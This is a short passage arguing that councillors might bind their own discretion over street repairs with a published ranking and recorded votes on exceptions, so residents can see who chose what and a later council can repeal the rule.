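Councillors may still have good reasons to limit their own discretion. If they keep sending repair crews to their own supporters' streets, they could agree to follow a published ranking and require a recorded vote for every exception. A resident whose street misses out would know which rule the council chose and who voted for exceptions to it. The next council could repeal the rule.
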